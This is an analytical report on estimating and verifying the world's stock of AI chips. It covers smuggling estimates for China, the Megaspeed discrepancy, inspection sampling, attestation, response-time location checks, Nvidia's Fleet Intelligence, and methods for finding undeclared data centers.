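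The total describes the end of 2025 and is already well out of date. In January 2026, Epoch AI put the stock at just over 15 million H100-equivalents, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Epoch AI published the ownership data in April 2026, in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, and nine days later corrected an error in its handling of Oracle's chips that had inflated the total by about 1 million, or 5%. It updated the underlying sales data on November 24, 2026. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of the TPU, the chip it makes with Google. Epoch AI finds that the capacity sold each quarter is doubling about every nine months. If the total stock has grown at the same rate, it reached about 40 million H100-equivalents around the end of September 2026.

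The total omits some chips. The ownership data cover Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei chips, but Epoch AI notes that they leave out the chips Meta and Microsoft design for themselves. They also leave out chips from Chinese makers other than Huawei, which come to about 200,000 H100-equivalents in ChinaTalk's figures. A balance built on this total could not reveal undeclared chips of these kinds, because its production side doesn't count them.

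### Knowing the owner without knowing the place

The figure of 15.7 million H100-equivalents with a known owner appears to be the sum of seven companies' estimated holdings. Nobody tracked those chips from the factory to a buyer. According to Epoch AI, five large technology companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, or about 14.3 million H100-equivalents. Adding the 852,000 that Epoch AI estimates for the cloud company CoreWeave and 550,000 for the AI developer xAI gives 15.7 million.

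For Nvidia chips, Epoch AI estimates those holdings mostly by dividing Nvidia's data center revenue among its customers. Nvidia says roughly what share of that revenue comes from its largest customers, financial analysts estimate each customer's part, and Epoch AI adjusts the results to fit what the companies say about their capital spending. Microsoft's estimated share, for example, is 21%. This is a reasonable way to estimate how much each company owns, but it doesn't provide the chips' serial numbers or addresses.

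The location of many purchased chips can remain unknown. Epoch AI estimates that Oracle bought just over 500,000 H100-equivalents of Nvidia chips in the first three quarters of 2025, and that about 250,000 were at Oracle's largest site, in Abilene, Texas, by September. The rest were presumably in Oracle's other data centers or in transit. Nvidia records a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, often a company that builds servers, so weeks or months can pass before the chips are running.

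Epoch AI's separate catalog of large data centers covers only 15% of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. That is about 3 million, so at least 12.7 million had a known owner but were not in a cataloged building. The catalog includes only facilities large and visible enough to verify from public sources, and a government could identify many of the others just by asking the seven companies. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats Epoch AI's data on Chinese computing systems as lower bounds, because they include only verified systems and China publishes little.

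A chip's owner may not be its user. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* says that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies have remote access to about 1 million H100-equivalents abroad (range 600,000 to 1.8 million), more than it estimates they have from any other source. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud providers what share of their capacity served Chinese companies, and none would say. If a register listed only owners, all of this capacity could be correctly declared and the register still wouldn't show who was using it.

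### How large a gap the world balance can detect

Every total in a balance has some error, so an inspector should expect a gap even if nobody is hiding anything. The inspector needs to work out how large a gap has to be before error is an unlikely explanation.

Suppose, for illustration, that the world total of 20.2 million has a standard error of 2%, and that the inspector knows the declared total exactly. The standard error is then 404,000 H100-equivalents. The inspector first chooses an alarm level that an honest world would exceed only 5% of the time, which for ordinary bell-shaped errors is 1.645 standard errors above zero:

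1.645 × 404,000 ≈ 665,000

If 665,000 H100-equivalents really were missing, the measured gap would fall below the alarm level half the time, because errors go in both directions. For the inspector to miss a real gap only 5% of the time, the gap has to be another 1.645 standard errors larger:

3.29 × 404,000 ≈ 1.3 million

A hidden stock of 1.4 million H100-equivalents, as much as xAI and CoreWeave owned together at the end of 2025, would be barely large enough to detect reliably.

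A standard error of 2% is optimistic for anyone working from public data. Epoch AI's correction for Oracle alone moved the total by 5%. At a standard error of 5%, the detectable gap grows to 3.3 million. Some errors in the estimates for different chips and quarters partly cancel out when the estimates are added together, but others don't. If the assumed price of an H100 is 5% too high, the estimated number sold is about 5% too low in every quarter, and collecting more quarters of data doesn't reduce this error.

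Missing chips become harder to detect as the total stock grows. With 40 million H100-equivalents and the same 2% error, the smallest detectable gap would be 2.6 million, so a gap that was detectable in 2025 could be too small to detect in a 2026 balance. Replacing production estimates with manufacturers' serial-number records might bring the error far below 2%. Another remedy is to draw up balances for individual firms, where inspectors can check invoices and count chips.

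### One firm's balance: Megaspeed

Megaspeed is a cloud provider based in Singapore, with data centers in Malaysia. According to press reporting quoted in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), it imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, containing at least 136,000 GPUs, between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. When Nvidia cataloged the servers and racks at Megaspeed's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000 GPUs.

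The opening stock was zero, since the company was new, so the simplest balance is:

136,000 − 86,000 = 50,000 GPUs

The gap is 37% of the imports, far more than a counting error would normally explain. Epoch AI estimates that it equals about 111,000 H100-equivalents, assuming that most of the chips were Blackwells. In the world balance, the same gap is about 0.5% of the total and would go unnoticed.

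This balance lacks figures for sales and scrap. Megaspeed may have lawfully resold some of the chips or returned faulty ones. Others could have been in a warehouse, waiting for a data center with enough power, which is normal for a growing cloud company. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025, CoreWeave was buying chips about five weeks before installing them. The two counts may also cover different dates. The word "equivalent" suggests that somebody calculated the number of GPUs from the number of racks rather than counting each one.

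The gap therefore justifies an investigation but doesn't show that anyone sent chips to China. Epoch AI includes the case in its database of alleged diversions and says that the company's chief executive is under scrutiny over close ties to China. It also cautions that, as of April 2026, most of the allegations in the database had not been proven in court. In its calculations, the number of these chips that went to China ranges from none to all 50,000.

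An inspector who had the serial numbers of the 136,000 imported GPUs could settle much of this. Subtracting those found at Megaspeed's sites would leave a list of the missing chips. The company could then produce a resale contract, a warehouse address or a return receipt for each one, and the inspector could check a sample with the buyers and the manufacturer. Without serial numbers, the inspector can only compare totals, which makes a plausible explanation for 30,000 chips hard to test.

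### Estimates of smuggling into China

Estimates of chip smuggling are probably the best available evidence of how many chips go missing, although smuggling is not the same as failing to declare. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents to China by the end of 2025, in breach of US export rules, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. World production figures include these chips. The makers sold them, but the buyers named on the invoices may no longer have them.

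#### The diversion route

Epoch AI made two estimates and combined them. The first starts outside China, with a database of chips that indictments or journalists say left the legal supply chain in 2024 and 2025. The alleged cases add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Nearly 90% of that total comes from two cases, an indictment involving employees of the server maker Supermicro and the Megaspeed case.

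Epoch AI then reduces the total, because some allegations may be wrong or exaggerated, and increases it, because some smuggling never comes to light. A rough version of the calculation shows how much depends on the second adjustment. Counting three-quarters of the Supermicro chips and half of the Megaspeed chips as having reached China, and all of the others, leaves about 190,000. Epoch AI assumes that reporting is about 80% accurate, which brings this down to about 152,000. Dividing by the share of smuggling that somebody detects gives the total:

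at 25% detected: 152,000 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 610,000

at 10% detected: 152,000 ÷ 0.10 ≈ 1.5 million

at 80% detected: 152,000 ÷ 0.80 ≈ 190,000

Epoch AI's full simulation gives a median of about 530,000 and a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million, so the assumed detection rate accounts for almost all of the interval's width. The median assumed rate is about 25%, with a 90% range of 10% to 80% in the report's main text but 10% to 60% in a note.

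Epoch AI based its detection rate partly on the rates for tax evasion, which it puts at 25%, and corporate fraud, which it puts at 33%. It argues that detection should be easier than for drug smuggling because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments. That is sensible, but nobody has measured the rate for chips. Measuring it would require finding smuggled chips by a method that doesn't depend on investigators or journalists having noticed them.

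#### The resale route

The second estimate is based on the market inside China, where selling export-controlled chips is legal and sellers need to attract customers. Epoch AI multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells. It assumes there were between 38 and 150 sellers in 2024, and that for most periods each sells between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. It then adds chips that bypass these sellers, assuming that about 82% go through them. The median estimate is about 700,000 H100-equivalents, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

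Every smuggled chip has to leave the legal supply chain and reach a user, so the two estimates should agree, and they roughly do. But some of the same reported deals appear on both lists. Epoch AI combines the estimates by averaging random draws from each, with more weight on the diversion estimate. It acknowledges that averaging raises the median and narrows the interval. The narrower interval would be fully justified only if the errors in the two estimates were unrelated, which the shared deals make doubtful.

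#### Other estimates

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, made an earlier estimate for 2024. Its *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) gives a median of about 140,000 chips and a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Besides press reports, its researchers looked at three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The sellers' claimed stock implied around 100,000 H100s, though CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable.

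ChinaTalk took the CNAS figure for 2024 and added its own simulation for 2025. The table gives the estimates in H100-equivalents, with 90% intervals in parentheses. Epoch AI converted the CNAS figure to H100-equivalents, and the result is below 140,000 because about a third of the chips in the CNAS estimate were older A100s.

| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) | none | none |
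| ChinaTalk | based on CNAS | 312,000 (176,000 to 565,000) | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000 to 419,000) | 480,000 (189,000 to 1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000 to 1.6 million) |

Epoch AI's figures are higher mainly because it assumes smugglers moved newer and more powerful chips. The estimates are closer when counted in physical chips.

The agreement among these three estimates is weaker confirmation than it looks because they are not independent. ChinaTalk built on the CNAS estimate, and Epoch AI modeled its resale route on CNAS's work, so a mistake by CNAS could affect all three. They also depend on the same few cases. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose 30%, from 240,000 to 312,000, when the Supermicro allegations became public. The increase came from prosecutors publishing what they knew, not from more chips crossing a border.

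ChinaTalk also compared two independent estimates of China's total computing capacity. One analyst added up every source of chips, including remote access, while another worked out how much computing China's AI models would need. Both arrived at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents before comparing results. This agreement gives some support to the total but provides little evidence about smuggling, because without any smuggled chips the first analyst's estimate would have been about 2.35 million, still well within its range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million.

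Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents have been smuggled. If all of them were missing from a world register, the shortfall would almost exactly equal the alarm level in the earlier calculation. A world balance would therefore have about an even chance of raising an alarm, even with a standard error of only 2%.

### Estimating what is on neither of two lists

A different method uses the overlap between two incomplete lists to estimate how many chips are on neither. Suppose a country's holders declare 800,000 chips, its sales records contain 700,000, and 650,000 serial numbers appear on both. The two lists together contain 850,000 different chips.

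Of the 700,000 chips in the sales records, holders declared 650,000, or about 93%. If they declared the same share of all chips in the country, then the 800,000 declared chips are also about 93% of the total:

total = 800,000 × 700,000 ÷ 650,000 ≈ 861,500

About 11,500 chips are therefore on neither list. Another 50,000 are in the sales records but were not declared, so about 61,500 chips are undeclared in total. Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake, by marking one catch, releasing it, and counting the marked fish in the next catch.

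The method doesn't require a figure for world production, but it does require accurate matching, using serial numbers on both lists or some other way to recognize the same chip twice. If typing errors stopped 10,000 of the 650,000 common chips from matching, the estimated total would rise to 875,000, and the estimated number of undeclared chips would rise by over a fifth, to 75,000.

The estimate's main weakness is that it assumes being on one list has nothing to do with being on the other. Someone who buys chips through an unofficial dealer to keep them out of the sales records is also unlikely to declare them. Suppose the country has another 100,000 chips whose owners avoid both lists. These chips don't change the number on either list (800,000 and 700,000) or the number on both (650,000), so the estimate remains 861,500. The true total is 961,500, and 111,500 chips are on neither list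 instead of 11,500.

The estimate is also too low even if evasive owners' chips sometimes appear on the lists. Suppose that a country has a million chips. Ordinary owners have 800,000, of which 95% are declared and 90% are in the sales records. Evasive owners have 200,000, of which 20% are on each list. If the lists are independent within each group, 800,000 chips are declared and 760,000 are in the sales records, with 692,000 on both lists. The formula gives a total of about 879,000, which is 121,000 too low. It implies that about 11,000 chips are on neither list, but the true number is 132,000.

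Estimating each group separately would correct this, but only if the inspector could tell which owners were evasive. A third list would help the inspector see that the first two were related, but the inspector still couldn't reliably estimate how many chips were missing from all three.

Choosing a better second list helps more. Nvidia's repair records would be a poor choice because, according to ChinaTalk, Nvidia would not service large clusters of smuggled chips, so the records would miss many of the same chips as the sales records. The manufacturer's test log would be much better, since it records each chip before any buyer can hide it. If the log contained every chip ever made, the inspector wouldn't need to estimate how many were on neither list, but would still need to find out which country the undeclared ones were in.

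## Checking the chips that have been declared

An estimate of how many chips a firm should have doesn't show that the chips on its declaration exist, so somebody has to check the chips themselves. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), a study for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes how such an inspection could work. The study mainly concerns whether exported chips stay where US rules allow them to be, but an inspector checking a register of declared chips would need to take much the same steps.

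### Documents and serial numbers

Before the visit, the firm sends the inspectors an inventory with serial numbers, a map of the racks, its shipping and receiving logs, and the names and credentials of the staff who will meet them. The inventory has to be final at this point, because the check would be worthless if the firm could change it after learning which chips the inspectors wanted to see.

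Inspectors also need records that the firm didn't write. BIS has quantities and end users from license applications and export filings, but these show everything ever shipped to a site, not what is there now. A site that received 20,000 chips and lawfully sold 5,000 would appear to be missing 5,000. According to Avellar and Grunewald, BIS's general record-keeping rules don't require inventory logs. BIS does require them from "validated end users" (foreign data centers it has approved in advance), which report twice a year.

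Even rough records can expose a large discrepancy. Suppose export filings show 10,000 H100s going to a building with a 2-megawatt electricity supply. At 700 watts per chip, the building could run at most 2,857 of them, even if it used no electricity for cooling. Inspectors could tell without checking serial numbers that most of the chips were either switched off or somewhere else.

### How many chips to check

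Checking every chip in a large data center would take too long, so inspectors choose a random sample. Suppose a firm lists *N* chips, of which *d* are absent, and the inspectors check *n*. The chance that they pick any particular chip is *n*/*N*, so the chance that one absent chip escapes is 1 − *n*/*N*. The chance that all *d* absent chips escape is about:

(1 − n/N)^d

The inspectors decide what chance of missing them all they can tolerate, *b*, and solve for the sample size:

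n ≈ N × (1 − b^(1/d))

The table shows the results for a list of 100,000 chips and a 5% chance of missing the problem.

| Chips absent | Checks needed |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 300 |
| 100 | about 2,950 |
| 10 | about 25,900 |
| 1 | 95,000 |

The formula is an approximation that slightly overstates the sample. With 1,000 chips absent, for example, an exact calculation gives 298.

The sample size depends almost entirely on the share of chips that are absent, not on the length of the list. If 1% are absent, 300 checks are enough whether the list has 100,000 chips or a million. Detecting a smaller share takes more work. At ten minutes per chip, 300 checks would take 50 hours, while 2,950 would take nearly 500.

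#### What the formula assumes

The inspectors must choose individual chips at random, even though it would be quicker to open a few servers and check everything inside. Suppose the 100,000 chips are in 12,500 servers of eight, and the 1,000 absent chips would have filled 125 of those servers. Checking all eight chips in each of 38 random servers covers 304 chips, but the chance of missing all the absent chips is 68%, because the inspectors have made only 38 random choices. If they chose the same number of chips individually, the chance would be 5%.

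The second assumption is that the firm gets little notice of the inspection. A firm that knows the date weeks ahead has time to bring in chips from another site, and the sample would then reflect the data center only as it was on inspection day. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that inspections could be scheduled or unannounced, depending on the risk and the company's record.

The formula also assumes that inspectors can always tell whether a chip is the one on the list. If they would recognize a substitute only half the time, they need twice as many checks, or about 600 to detect that 1,000 chips are missing. If they would recognize it one time in ten, they need about 3,000, and if they can't recognize it at all, no sample is large enough.

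#### Innocent mismatches

Some listed chips will be absent because they broke. Avellar and Grunewald cite an operational study at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, which found that about 0.45% of 1,056 Nvidia chips needed replacing each year. That is only about five chips a year, so the rate is uncertain. At this rate, a firm with 100,000 chips would replace about 450 a year. If it updated its inventory every six months, up to 225 listed chips could be gone before the next update.

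Even if the firm was honest, inspectors who checked 300 chips just before that update would have about a 50% chance of finding at least one missing, so one missing chip doesn't prove a violation. Inspectors need the repair log and the manufacturer's record of returned chips.

### Testing that the equipment is genuine

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Supermicro, but not the company itself, with conspiring to divert servers to China. The indictment alleges that the people who showed equipment to inspectors misrepresented what it was. One defendant, a contractor named Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty to four counts in October, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Another defendant, Supermicro's co-founder Wally Liaw, denies the charges, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case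 ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026). The third, Ruei-Tsang Chang, was a fugitive when the US Department of Justice published *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*.

Inspectors can't identify a chip by its label alone, because someone could have put a sticker with that serial number on a different chip. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors look for signs of tampering, test whether the equipment works, and check the people who meet them against the credentials the company sent in advance.

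A stronger test is attestation, in which an advanced AI chip proves its identity using a unique secret key stored inside it. The inspector sends the chip a random number, the chip uses its key to compute a reply, and the inspector checks the reply against the public key that the manufacturer has on record for that chip. A different chip would not have the right key, and nobody can reuse an old reply because the number is new each time.

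Attestation takes longer than reading a label, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest screening chips by serial number first and then confirming with attestation. If the first screen can be fooled, the inspectors should attest a random part of the sample rather than only the chips that look suspicious. Attestation only works on a chip that is switched on and working. Spare chips in a storeroom have to be installed in a server first, and a dead chip can't be attested, so the manufacturer may have to identify it.

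### Comparing the declaration with sales records

All of these checks start from the firm's own list, so none of them can reveal a chip that isn't on it, however large the sample.

Suppose the firm declares 100,000 chips and has another 2,000 elsewhere. If the inspectors draw their sample from the manufacturer's sales records, which show 102,000 chips going to the firm, the sample can include undeclared chips. The inspectors check whether each sampled chip's serial number is on the declaration. The same formula applies, with *N* = 102,000 and *d* = 2,000, and about 150 checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one undeclared chip.

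If both lists are electronic, the inspectors don't need to sample, because a computer can compare all 102,000 serial numbers in seconds. Sampling is useful when each comparison takes work, for example when the manufacturer refuses to hand over its complete customer records or the inspectors have to follow a chip through several companies' paperwork.

Avellar and Grunewald describe how auditors would take a random sample of exported chips and compare the export license and invoice for each with the carrier's tracking data, the air waybill or bill of lading (which records what the carrier took on board), and the warehouse's receiving log. A shipment that appears on the invoice but not in the warehouse log needs an explanation.

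Avellar and Grunewald rate these checks as low in effectiveness, partly because companies can forge documents. Many chips also change hands several times. Nvidia sells some directly to customers and others through server makers, a few large distributors, and many more small resellers around the world. Auditors tracing a chip through the resellers would need records from foreign companies, which may have no duty to provide them. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that the checks are most practical for direct sales by American companies and their subsidiaries. The checks would therefore be weakest for chips sold through resellers, where I expect a large part of any undeclared chips to be.

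The study also proposes an online platform where exporters would report on their customers. BIS could automatically compare these reports with licenses and shipment records, and flag any large customer without a report. This would test whether the reports were complete, although customers supplied by smuggling would not appear in the shipment records either.

### Five ways to check a chip

Sending inspectors to every data center would be expensive. The Trump administration requested $450 million for BIS for the 2027 fiscal year, and Avellar and Grunewald don't expect this to close the agency's resource gap even if Congress approves it. They suggest BIS could accredit private auditors, but no such system exists yet. They also compare on-site visits with cheaper alternatives. The table shows how intrusive and effective they rate each method, along with what a successful check would show.

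| Check | Cost | Intrusion | Effectiveness | What a successful check shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | High, mainly labor | Invasive | High | The sampled chips were in the building that day |
| Fixed video cameras | Lower than a visit | Relatively invasive, during setup only | Medium | Equipment in view stayed where it was, if the video is genuine |
| Video walkthrough | Lower than a visit | Relatively invasive | Medium | Staff could show the requested chips on demand, if the video is genuine |
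| Random return request | No travel, but needs secure storage and trained staff | Relatively invasive | High | The holder could produce the requested chip within a day or two |
| Response-time check | Under $1 million for firmware, plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year | Not invasive | High | A reply using the chip's key came from within a certain distance |

Avellar and Grunewald say the ratings are their own judgment, not test results. A high rating means the check is hard to evade for state-backed buyers, companies using intermediaries, and specialized smuggling brokers. That rating seems generous for on-site inspections, given the Supermicro allegation, unless inspectors test the equipment as well as look at it.

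#### Video

For continuous monitoring, a data center would install fixed cameras, each within view of another that would record any tampering. Each camera would hold a cryptographic certificate so the auditor could confirm which device the video came from. The IAEA uses tamper-resistant cameras to watch nuclear material between visits, but these are not for sale, so data centers would have to use commercial ones.

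In a walkthrough, a staff member carries the camera and the auditor decides where to go. The auditor might ask staff to show a particular rack, open a server, or hold up a code. These unpredictable requests make it harder to substitute a recording. AI systems that generate video in real time could weaken this protection, which is the main reason both kinds of video check have only a medium rating. Video also can't show whether a chip works, although staff can show the auditor the data center's monitoring screens.

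#### Return requests

Instead of sending inspectors, BIS could choose serial numbers at random and ask the holders to send those chips to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office within, say, 24 to 48 hours. Staff there would examine each chip, check its identity and send it back. The short deadline would make it harder to retrieve a chip from another country in time, and a courier's record would show where the shipment began.

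A return request can test whether declarations are complete if BIS draws the serial numbers from sales records. The company that bought the chip then has to produce it or explain where it went, even if it never declared the chip. Avellar and Grunewald propose a central registry of serial numbers and owners for this purpose. Ideally, the registry would include chips that foreign companies resell to other countries, but this requires cooperation that some governments may not give.

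They argue that the requests would add only a small fraction to the chip replacements that data centers already make. That depends on how large the sample is relative to the number of chips. A firm with 100,000 chips replaces about 450 a year at the rate they cite, so asking it for 300 would add two-thirds to that number. If BIS spread the 300 requests across a million exported chips, they would add about 7% to the 4,500 replacements. But the test would be weaker, because it would reliably detect only a loss of 10,000 chips or more across the whole million.

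The 300 chips would also need to be stored with care, since at about $31,000 per H100 they would be worth more than $9 million. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few places with a high risk of diversion, such as Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, and keeping a stock of replacement chips to lend to holders.

### Locating a chip by its response time

Response-time checks work because no signal can travel faster than light. A trusted server, often called a landmark, sends the chip a random number from a known location and times the reply. The chip uses its secret key to compute the reply, so the reply shows which chip answered.

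Light travels about 300 kilometers per millisecond in a vacuum and about 200 in optical fiber. The signal has to go to the chip and back, so the distance is at most half of what it could cover in the measured time:

maximum distance = speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Suppose a landmark in Singapore gets a reply from a chip after 2 milliseconds. The chip can be no more than 200 kilometers away by fiber, or 300 kilometers at the speed of light in a vacuum. A reply from southern China, roughly 2,000 kilometers away, would take at least 13 milliseconds even at the faster speed, so the chip that replied is not in China.

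A slow reply proves much less than a fast one. The chip may be far away, but the network may also be congested, or the signal may have taken an indirect route. The chip also needs time to compute its reply, and every extra millisecond adds at least 100 kilometers to the maximum distance. A 20-millisecond reply from a chip declared to be in Singapore therefore doesn't show whether the chip is still there, even if its owner is honest.

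The method works well when the permitted location is far from the prohibited one. Hanoi is less than 200 kilometers from China, so a landmark there would need a reply within about a millisecond to exclude a chip across the border, which in practice leaves the chip almost no time to compute. A reply also places the chip only within a circle around the landmark. Replies to several landmarks can narrow the area, but confirming that a chip is in the particular building listed in a register would still need another kind of check.

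If inspectors assume a typical internet speed when converting reply time into distance, a chip with an unusually direct connection will appear closer than it is. Using the speed of light avoids this error but makes the circle larger. Avellar and Grunewald recommend placing many landmarks near high-risk countries, which keeps honest replies fast and the circles small.

The calculation is also only as reliable as the secret key and the landmarks. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider the key the main weakness, because anyone who extracted it could make the chip appear to be somewhere else. They assume the opponent is a government, and think the method would probably need more tamper-resistant chips or an additional processor beside each existing chip. Avellar and Grunewald are more optimistic about current hardware. They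 point to a basic prototype that works on the H100, and propose a firmware update. Both views could be right, because current chips may be secure enough to stop a smuggling broker but not a government.

Response-time checks are cheap at a large scale. A network of landmarks that costs $12.5 million a year and covers a million chips would cost $12.50 per chip each year. Unlike an inspection, the check can also run every day. But a chip in transit or in a warehouse can't respond, so the inspector can't distinguish a chip awaiting installation from one that has disappeared. If the list of chips to contact comes from the factory, the inspector can at least ask about those that have been silent for a long time, but a list from the holders would omit undeclared chips, so the inspector would never contact them.

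### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia already has software, now called Fleet Intelligence, that reports the location of its chips. It introduced the software in December 2025, mainly to help data center operators monitor their equipment. Customers install a program on their servers that sends information about the chips, including their location, to a service Nvidia runs. The program can't switch a chip off. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, thought it was unlikely to do much against smuggling because operators could decline to use it.

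Nvidia has since begun requiring enrollment, starting with cloud companies in Southeast Asia that wanted to become official Nvidia partners, according to people familiar with the requirement, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* (2026). The tool remained voluntary for everyone else, and Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from every customer using it.

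On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require all neoclouds (companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use the Fleet Intelligence tool. During an audit, the tool would help them show BIS where their chips are. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that Nvidia will also continue to check products at customers' sites after delivery.

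Nvidia has not given a starting date or explained exactly how it will verify locations during audits, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). The tool supports Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, but it offers cryptographic attestation only for the last two. The H100 is a Hopper chip, so the tool would provide weaker evidence of its identity. Nvidia also hasn't disclosed penalties for companies that fail to comply, according to TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities* (2026). It could presumably refuse to sell them more chips.

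Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 GPUs. Even if all were Blackwells, they would equal about 250,000 H100s, less than 1% of a world stock that had probably reached 40 million H100-equivalents by September 2026. Megaspeed alone imported more GPUs than the tool covers. Coverage should grow as neoclouds enroll, but the new requirement doesn't apply to American cloud companies or to foreign firms that use their own chips, and anyone with smuggled chips has no reason to install the software.

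Nvidia's own counts raise a similar problem. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said Nvidia had "counted every one" of the GPUs in Megaspeed's deployments. At a Senate hearing on December 3, Senator Elizabeth Warren called this a lie and said that some of the company's chips were reportedly appearing in Shanghai (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Her claim remains an allegation, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. But even an accurate count of the chips at a customer's known sites could not settle the dispute, because it would leave out chips that had gone elsewhere.

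*Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang told the same hearing he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips. In a letter to the Commerce Department published by the Senate Banking Committee, senators asked BIS to review licenses for advanced Nvidia chips going to China and intermediaries in Southeast Asia. They also asked it not to renew any of these licenses until it had carried out independent, in-person checks of the end users. Independent checks would keep Nvidia's commercial interest from influencing the count.

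## Searching for undeclared data centers

Inspectors can search for undeclared chips by looking for the buildings that house them. Large groups of AI chips need a lot of electricity and cooling, so a data center is often easier to find than the chips inside it. How easy it is to find depends mostly on its size. A rented hall with 2,000 undeclared chips, like the one in the first example, would use about 2 megawatts, as much as some large hospitals use.

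### What each kind of evidence shows

Anyone can buy satellite images of a country without its consent. Epoch AI, which surveys the world's largest AI data centers, looks for three features that together distinguish data centers from warehouses and factories: cooling equipment beside the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation nearby. Free Sentinel-2 satellite images show cleared land and new buildings, but counting the fans on a cooling unit requires commercial images with a resolution of about 30 centimeters or better. Even the best images don't show who owns the chips or what the chips are used for.

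Aircraft and drones can take sharper pictures than satellites, from the side as well as from above. Thermal video from drones can also help show whether a data center is running. But these flights require access to a country's airspace, which a government hiding a large site would probably refuse. Aerial pictures also show only the outside of a building, so they are little better than satellite images if the outside looks ordinary.

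Electricity records can help identify a data center because it draws power at a steady rate day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at some hours than at others. Scher and colleagues suggest visiting any site with unusually high consumption, which might mean inspecting every aluminum smelter to check that none has become a data center. The electricity company has to cooperate, and its records don't cover power that a site generates for itself.

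Building permits can reveal a data center before it exists. Diesel backup generators pollute the air, so American data centers normally need an air quality permit. The application often gives the number of generators and their capacity. But backup capacity is sometimes much lower than the data center's power use, and local governments differ in what they publish. The relevant permit may also be in another state. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes how xAI installed gas turbines in Mississippi to power its Colossus 2 data center across the border in Memphis, Tennessee.

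Inspectors could search for undeclared data centers by tracing chip and server purchases. Scher and colleagues propose collecting several years of sales records from chip companies, distributors and server makers such as Dell and Supermicro. They argue that even a secret government project probably bought its chips through a traceable channel at some point. The records would show who bought the chips, but inspectors would still have to find out where the buyer put them.

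#### Staff, whistleblowers and inspections

Building and running a data center takes researchers, operators, cooling technicians and equipment sellers, any of whom might talk. Suppose 200 people know about an undeclared site, and each has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody reports it is:

0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 13%

If 20 people know about an undeclared data center and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that none of them does is 82%. The 1% is only an illustration, and real colleagues don't decide independently, because their employer may have chosen them all for their loyalty or threatened them all in the same way.

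Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how well whistleblower programs work, because that depends on the number and loyalty of accomplices. How well interviews work depends on whether accomplices can lie undetected. Baker and colleagues still count whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence among their six main ways of verifying an AI agreement, and treat satellite images as a less robust supplement. Whistleblower programs and interviews need no new technology, and a government may be able to gather intelligence without the other side's consent. However, other countries may find that intelligence hard to check, which matters if the government wants them to act on it.

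Inspections can settle suspicions raised by other evidence, because the server racks and cooling equipment inside a large data center make its purpose obvious. Before asking to enter, inspectors might check the site with sensors that pick up vibration, noise or electromagnetic emissions. These sensors are most helpful if the site is underground. They have to be close to it, so they can help confirm a suspicion, but inspectors can't use them to search a whole country.

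### How detection gets harder as sites get smaller

Koopmanschap and Barten examine how well these methods work on facilities of four sizes. The table summarizes their analysis for sites that nobody is deliberately hiding.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Cooling | What looks similar | Detection from outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Very large outdoor plant | Heavy industry | Works |
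| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Few buildings of the same size | Mostly works |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets | Much harder |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Millions of commercial buildings | Not feasible |

Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts. A site that size needs heavy electrical infrastructure, such as large transmission lines, which can be visible even in public satellite images.

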